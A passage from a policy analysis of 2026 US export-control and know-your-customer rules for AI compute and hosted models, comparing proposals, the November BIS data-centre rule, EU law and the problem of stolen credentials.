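The comparison with PGP doesn't hold for enforcement, because access to a hosted model is easier to cut off. Anyone with a copy of PGP could keep using it and sharing it, whatever the government later decided. Users of a hosted model have no copy, so the provider can cut them off, as Anthropic did to all of a model's users in one evening. Even someone who stole a frontier model's weights would usually need a data centre to run them, whereas PGP ran on an ordinary home computer.

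That is less reassuring against the adversaries Lutnick named, because governments have data centres. Solicitors Journal also notes that the open models catching up with closed ones often need much less hardware. Export controls on a hosted model can therefore delay a foreign government's access to a capability, which may be worthwhile if defenders use the time to repair their systems, but the June order also cut off defenders' access to Fable.

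### Users outside the United States

Foreign customers learned in June that they could lose an American model overnight because of a dispute they had no part in. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown caused uncertainty among allies who had lost cyber capabilities. The licence requirement did not exempt allies, and American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos.

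The immediate damage was probably modest. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few businesses were likely to depend on it, and they could switch to Anthropic's older models. The precedent matters more, because Commerce could issue the same kind of letter about a model that hospitals and banks have used for a year. Commerce has published no criteria for issuing these letters, and Spencer Fane points out that customers got no notice, hearing or appeal.

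Contracts offer customers little protection against government orders. Research described in Solicitors Journal found that AI vendors' standard terms often excuse the provider from supplying the service when there is such an order, while the customer usually still has to pay. A large customer may be able to negotiate a refund or the right to leave. For most others, the practical defence is to keep a second model ready, preferably one that a different government controls or that they can run themselves.

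RUSI expects restrictions like these to push countries towards their own AI systems and open-weight models. The shutdown gave supporters of this shift a vivid example, though the European Commission had proposed a law to strengthen European cloud and AI capacity before Lutnick sent his letter. Many countries cannot afford to build a frontier model but can readily use an open-weight one from China. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If more governments do the same, American providers will have fewer foreign users to check, and the US government will have less influence over what those users do with AI.

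## Rules and proposals that would make customer checks compulsory

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered one company to exclude foreigners but didn't specify how. Most other schemes instead require companies to identify their customers, and sometimes to report that information to the government. Nearly all of these schemes concern access to compute, and few clearly apply to hosted models.

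A customer who rents processors can run any software on them. They might train a new model or run an open-weight one with its safeguards removed, and the cloud company often can't tell which. A customer of a hosted model gets only answers, which the provider can refuse to give. Lawmakers have worried more about customers who rent processors. These customers are also easier to pick out, because training a frontier model takes thousands of processors for months. A customer planning a break-in with a hosted model might need only a few hundred requests, so a check that applies only above a large amount of computing will miss them, however capable the model is.

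### Egan and Heim's proposal

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), AI policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out processors to run KYC checks on customers who might be training frontier models. They considered this more precise than limiting chip sales, because a cloud company can measure how much computing a customer uses and cut the customer off at any time, whereas a chip is hard to recall once it has left the country. A government could therefore let a foreign university rent a few hundred processors but not ten thousand.

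The checks would begin above a computing threshold that the government sets with industry and keeps revising. A fixed threshold would cover more ordinary developers each year as their use of computing grows. It might also eventually miss dangerous models, because better training methods would let developers build them with less computing. Above the threshold, cloud companies would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government, which would need staff able to judge the reports. Egan and Heim also wanted other countries to join, because customers could otherwise avoid the American checks by renting abroad.

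A customer could split a training run among several cloud companies and stay below the threshold at each. This is slow and difficult, because the processors have to exchange data constantly, but it gets easier as the threshold rises. The scheme also doesn't check customers who only send prompts to another company's model.

### The 2024 draft rule

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers to disguise where their attacks came from. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained certain large models. Commerce published a draft rule combining the two requirements in January 2024.

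The draft covered every US company that rents out computing, along with its foreign resellers. They would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number, means of payment and network addresses. If the customer was a company, they would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning people who held at least 25% of it or exercised substantial control over it. Each cloud company could have chosen how to verify these details, with or without documents, but would have had to describe its method to Commerce and certify every year that it was following that method.

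These identity checks would have applied to all foreign customers, however little they used, from a student on a free trial to a company renting ten thousand processors. Americans would have faced some checking too, because a cloud company has to establish that they are American.

The duty to report training was narrower, covering large models that could help with cyberattacks. The draft left the technical definition for later. Biden's order had used an interim threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> total calculations in a training run.

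The draft covered services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined". A hosted model is predefined software, so a customer who only sends prompts would probably have been outside the rule. The rule could still have affected people using hosted models on the big cloud platforms, because an AWS account opened to use Claude on Bedrock can also be used to rent a server. AWS would probably have checked foreign customers when they opened the account. A customer who went directly to Anthropic or OpenAI would have avoided the check.

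Cloud companies objected that the checks would be expensive and would drive foreign customers to competitors abroad. They also doubted that they could supervise resellers in other countries, or collect so much personal data without breaking those countries' privacy laws. The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without adopting the rule, and Trump immediately revoked the 2023 order on which the training reports depended. He kept his own 2021 order, so the identity checks remain a draft that Commerce could revive without a new law.

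California came closer to a binding rule in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train the most expensive models, and to have a way to shut those customers down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September for reasons broader than the customer checks, and the AI safety law he signed a year later omitted them. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published model legislation on customer checks.

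### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote access to items on the export control list, as it already controls shipments of those items. It contains no customer check or computing threshold, so Commerce would have to write those afterwards.

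The bill had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 and lapsed in the same way.

Whether the Act would cover hosted models depends on what counts as the controlled item. The weights of advanced models are no longer on the control list, but the chips that run them are. Commerce could argue that a person in Shanghai who sends Claude a prompt is remotely accessing those chips. A provider could answer that the customer has access only to a service and can't use the chips for anything else. If Congress wants the Act to cover hosted models, it would do better to say so in the bill than to leave the question to a court.

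### The November 2026 rule

Without waiting for Congress, the Commerce Department has made customer checks compulsory for many data centres outside the United States. The rule, from its export-control bureau, BIS, has applied since 19 November 2026 and works indirectly, through the companies that sell the data centres chips.

Exporters need a licence to knowingly supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Restricted companies are those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. BIS decides on licences case by case.

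BIS calculates a chip's processing performance by multiplying the number of trillions of operations the chip can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its processing performance is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing the threshold of 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a data centre crosses the threshold with its 758th H100. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the equivalents for other chips.

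| Chip | Processing performance of one chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a low threshold for a rule about frontier models. Running at 40% of their top speed, 758 H100s training a model on 16-bit numbers would perform about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year, and would need more than ten years to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in Biden's order. WilmerHale points out that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. One advantage of a low threshold is that it leaves companies less room to split their work among several data centres.

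BIS counts all restricted companies at a data centre together. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 400 H100s to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary and another 400 to a start-up in Hong Kong. Each rental is below 758, but they total 800, so anyone who knowingly sells the centre more advanced chips needs a licence. BIS also combines the totals for "linked" data centres, which share work over a network. Unconnected centres count separately, so a Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of two such centres.

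The rule doesn't apply to data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video on a social media app, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. This exemption doesn't cover any system that generates text, images or other content.

### Who checks whom

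According to National Law Review, BIS expects a company selling chips to a data centre to obtain details of the data centre's KYC checks on its customers and be able to hand them over. The checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

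This presumption makes the rule much stronger, because a seller that is liable only for what it knows has little reason to ask awkward questions. Under this rule, a data centre's refusal to answer counts against the seller, so a data centre that wants more chips has to identify its customers.

Whether a customer needs a licence depends on where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the data centre must look for any ownership or control from a restricted country. BIS says in the rule's preamble that it wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Law firms describe the licence test differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes companies that individuals in China own or control, whereas most other law firms mention only headquarters and parent companies.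 The difference would matter to a woman in Shanghai who personally owns a software company in Singapore, since her company has no parent.

The data centre also needs a licence if it starts to provide too much computing to restricted companies after its chips arrive, even if it had no part in importing them. Sellers that ship chips without a licence must warn the buyer about this, as National Law Review notes. There is no exemption for products with a small proportion of American parts, so a foreign server maker can't avoid the rule by building the chips into its own product.

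Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't get one "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. Operators that depend on new American chips every year or two would take that threat seriously.

BIS now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter sends BIS monthly reports. Amazon and Microsoft can therefore keep getting chips for their Singapore data centres more easily than a Singaporean competitor can.

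BIS had tried a similar idea on Chinese buyers in a January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which allows it to license some chips for China if the buyer runs KYC checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. American officials would have difficulty verifying such checks inside China, whereas in Malaysia or Singapore they can at least withhold the next shipment.

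### Whether the rule reaches hosted models

The November rule clearly covers a Chinese company that rents processors in Malaysia to run its own software, but it's less clear whether the rule covers one that sends prompts to Claude or GPT running in the same building.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) doesn't seem to cover customers who only send prompts to a hosted model. The aim stated in its summary is to keep companies in countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models, and sending prompts isn't training. The threshold is also based on the number of chips rented, and these customers don't rent any.

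BIS took a similar position in its 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud services. The law firm Wiley thinks the new rule narrows that position without completely overturning it (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

But the rule also covers some indirect access. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it applies when a data centre's customer is not restricted but trains models for a restricted company, helps to train them, or supplies models to it. If Google rented space in a foreign data centre, ran Gemini there and sold access to Tencent's Singapore subsidiary, whether it was "supplying" a model would depend on whether the word means handing over a copy or answering requests. Frontier developers don't hand over copies of their hosted models, so only the second meaning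 would cover such sales.

If answering requests does count, someone has to decide how to count it. If a model runs on 50,000 H100s abroad and 1% of its requests come from restricted companies, their share of the computing is equivalent to 500 chips, which is under the threshold. At 2% it would be 1,000 chips, and the data centre would need a licence. But any request might go to any of the chips, so BIS could instead treat every customer as having access to all 50,000. The threshold would then be meaningless, because one small customer would exceed it.

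Microsoft has the most at stake, because it serves OpenAI's models to Chinese companies from data centres in places such as Singapore. Renting 758 H100s for a year at $3 an hour each would cost about $20 million. Microsoft was reportedly discussing a deal with ByteDance worth $500 million, 25 times as much. Even though much of the price of a hosted model pays for things other than chips, that deal would probably use well over the threshold. WilmerHale finds no exception in the data-centre rule for American operators. If the rule covers hosted models, Microsoft would need a licence to keep serving ByteDance from Singapore. It could instead move ByteDance's requests to Virginia, where the rule doesn't apply and ByteDance would get the same answers from the same models.

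On the most reasonable reading, nobody needs a licence to send a prompt, but a company serving models from abroad to Chinese groups on this scale can't be sure it doesn't need one. BIS could settle the question by defining what it means to supply a model. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Microsoft has good reason to ask for a definition.

### The dispute over legal authority

WilmerHale thinks the rule departs from BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing and appears to expand BIS's authority to cover a service provided by companies outside the United States. The firm adds that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because BIS thought it needed the extra power. BIS's push for the act is better evidence of a gap in the law than the House's vote, since BIS presumably knows its own powers well.

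BIS can argue that it is still regulating chips, because the licence attaches to the export or transfer of hardware. It has long barred exports for particular uses, such as weapons programmes, and on this view what a data centre does with the chips is just another use. The argument is strong for new shipments but weaker for chips that have been in Johor since 2024. BIS treats a change in how the owner uses those chips as a "transfer (in-country)", a term that its regulations already define to include a change of end use. A court would have to decide whether renting a chip to a new customer is the kind of change Congress had in mind.

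The 90-day requirement has the weakest legal basis. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift. A company that misses the deadline may not be breaking a specific rule, but it still risks losing access to new chips.

BIS has also applied a new interpretation of an existing rule to past exports. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, even if the companies are elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeated this requirement in May. BIS now says it also covered data centres where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing. BIS advises companies that broke this rule to report themselves.

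This interpretation covers some data centres that the new threshold does not. A data centre with 1,000 H100s that rents 600 of them to a Chinese company is below the threshold of 12 million, but the Chinese company has more than half of the computing. National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule did not expressly cover rented computing, and that many companies in China and Southeast Asia will be surprised to learn that they have been breaking it for three years. Morrison Foerster also calls BIS's claims about earlier arrangements contestable. Given BIS's published opinions, the companies have a fair complaint. BIS's position would be easier to defend if it applied the new interpretation only from now on.

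The rule's unusual origin adds to the uncertainty. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale thinks this suggests that officials disagreed about whether to issue it. If so, personnel changes could affect how strictly BIS enforces it.

### European and international rules

The EU's AI Act applies directly to hosted models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk". Since August 2025, developers of models that pose this risk have had to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against attack, and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The threshold concerns the model, so a customer's usage and its parent company's location make no difference.

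The Act doesn't require know-your-customer checks. The code of practice that accompanies it, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, lists limiting API access to vetted users as one possible safeguard. The code is voluntary, and a developer can choose other safeguards if they reduce the risk enough. The vetted tiers that developers already have for cyber models are this kind of safeguard. They go beyond what European law requires, so developers could withdraw them if they found a cheaper way to meet the same standard.

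Britain has sought voluntary promises from AI companies. At a summit it organised with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set limits on the risks they would accept from their models. They didn't promise to verify their customers, and each company chooses its own safeguards.

### The schemes and the four test cases

The table shows what each scheme would do if the company responsible followed it honestly.

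| Scheme | Person in a blocked country | Singapore subsidiary | Customer of a relay | Thief with a stolen credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim (proposal) | No check for prompts | Checked if it rents enough computing | No check | No check beyond the victim's |
| 2024 draft rule (not adopted) | Checked on opening a general cloud account | Checked in the same way, including its beneficial owners | No check, but the relay's operator is checked when renting an American server | No check beyond the victim's |
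| Remote Access Security Act (not law) | Depends on later rules | Depends on later rules | Depends on later rules | Depends on later rules |
| November 2026 rule (in force) | No check | Data centre must look into its ownership; a licence may be needed above 12 million | Little effect, because the relay hides the customer | No check beyond the victim's |
| EU AI Act and its code (Act in force, code voluntary) | Only if the developer limits access to vetted users | Same | Same, and the vetted user may be the relay | No customer check; security duty mainly protects the model |

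The 2024 draft rule didn't cover the models, but it would have worked surprisingly well against relays, which run on rented servers. Hosting companies would have had to identify foreigners who rented servers in the United States, where the cluster that Team Cymru studied was located. Relay operators would then have needed someone to pass the check, or a server in another country. Many would probably have moved, since a relay can run on a cheap server almost anywhere, but American investigators would have had names for those who stayed.

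The November rule is aimed most directly at the Singapore subsidiary, but it covers the company only when it rents processors. OpenAI can still treat the company as an ordinary customer, even if it counts as a restricted user when it rents from a data centre in Johor.

### What the schemes do about stolen credentials

None of the American schemes does much about stolen credentials, because their checks apply to the victim rather than the thief. Theft is a smaller problem for rules on compute access than for rules on hosted models. To train a model on 758 H100s through a stolen account, a thief would have to use them for months, and someone would notice because the victim would be charged about $55,000 a day at $3 per chip per hour. A thief who wants answers from a hosted model can get them in an afternoon.

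Under the 2024 draft, a cloud company with an approved programme for detecting and responding to abuse of its service could have asked Commerce to exempt it from the identity checks. This would have rewarded companies for monitoring accounts after sign-up, which is when accounts are stolen. A future version could improve on this by keeping the identity checks and explicitly requiring the programme to cover stolen accounts.

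European security law already requires cloud companies to report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. An incident can count as significant if it could cost the cloud company more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is less. If a thief runs up a $1 million bill that the customer has to pay, the cloud company may have lost nothing, so the theft may not meet that test. It could still qualify under another, for example if it threatened to disrupt the service severely.

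AI-specific laws mostly protect model weights. The EU's AI Act requires developers to secure the model and the machines it runs on, and California's 2025 law requires them to report unauthorised access to a model's weights when it leads to death or injury. Someone who steals an API key can get answers from the model without taking its weights.

A useful law could be fairly short. It could require low default spending caps and make cloud companies report thefts above a certain amount, say $10,000, to a public body that publishes totals without naming victims. These reports would provide the first reliable count of such thefts. Cloud companies already investigate many theft complaints before deciding on refunds, so they would have some basis for the reports. They would object that they often can't tell theft from a billing dispute, which is true in some cases.

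### Objections and replies

The cost of checks matters most for small customers. If verification costs a provider $2, it adds a tenth to the first month of a $20 subscription. The same $2 hardly matters when a data centre buys 758 H100s for about $19 million, at $25,000 each. This favours the high thresholds Egan and Heim proposed over the 2024 draft, which would have required checks on a student signing up for a free trial. The November rule is more of a burden for a data centre with no Chinese customers, because it still has to show its suppliers that it has none.

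The strength of the privacy objection depends on whom the scheme checks. The 2024 draft would have collected names, contact details and network addresses from a vast number of individuals. The November rule mainly concerns companies, which have less claim to privacy but have trade secrets to protect. A data centre operator in Malaysia may not want a chip seller to know who rents its machines, particularly if the seller also runs a cloud business. An independent auditor could check the customer list and tell the seller only whether the total is above the threshold. BIS would then have to trust the auditor or be able to inspect the list itself.

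The hardest objection to answer is that customers will go elsewhere. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that Chinese models processed roughly 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a large aggregator, in mid-2026. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, so the figure overstates how far ordinary businesses have switched, but it shows that many customers can leave if an American provider asks too many questions. France's President Macron warned at the G7 summit in June that if the United States could switch its models off overnight, the damage would extend to American AI companies.

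Supporters of checks can reply that most customers who leave will do so because of price or the fear of being cut off, and that a passport check is a minor annoyance by comparison. This is plausible for companies but less convincing for individuals, who can download a Chinese model without giving their name.

Open-weight models weaken checks on customers of hosted models more than they weaken compute checks. If a restricted user can download a model that is nearly as good, checking the customers of hosted models achieves little, except for the few tasks where the best models are well ahead. Compute checks still apply because open-weight models need processors to run on. These checks would catch a company that wanted to serve such a model to millions of people on rented American chips, but not a small group that ran one on a few dozen processors. That is far below the November threshold and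 enough to do a great deal of harm. Lowering the threshold enough to include that group would also bring in thousands of universities, hospitals and start-ups.
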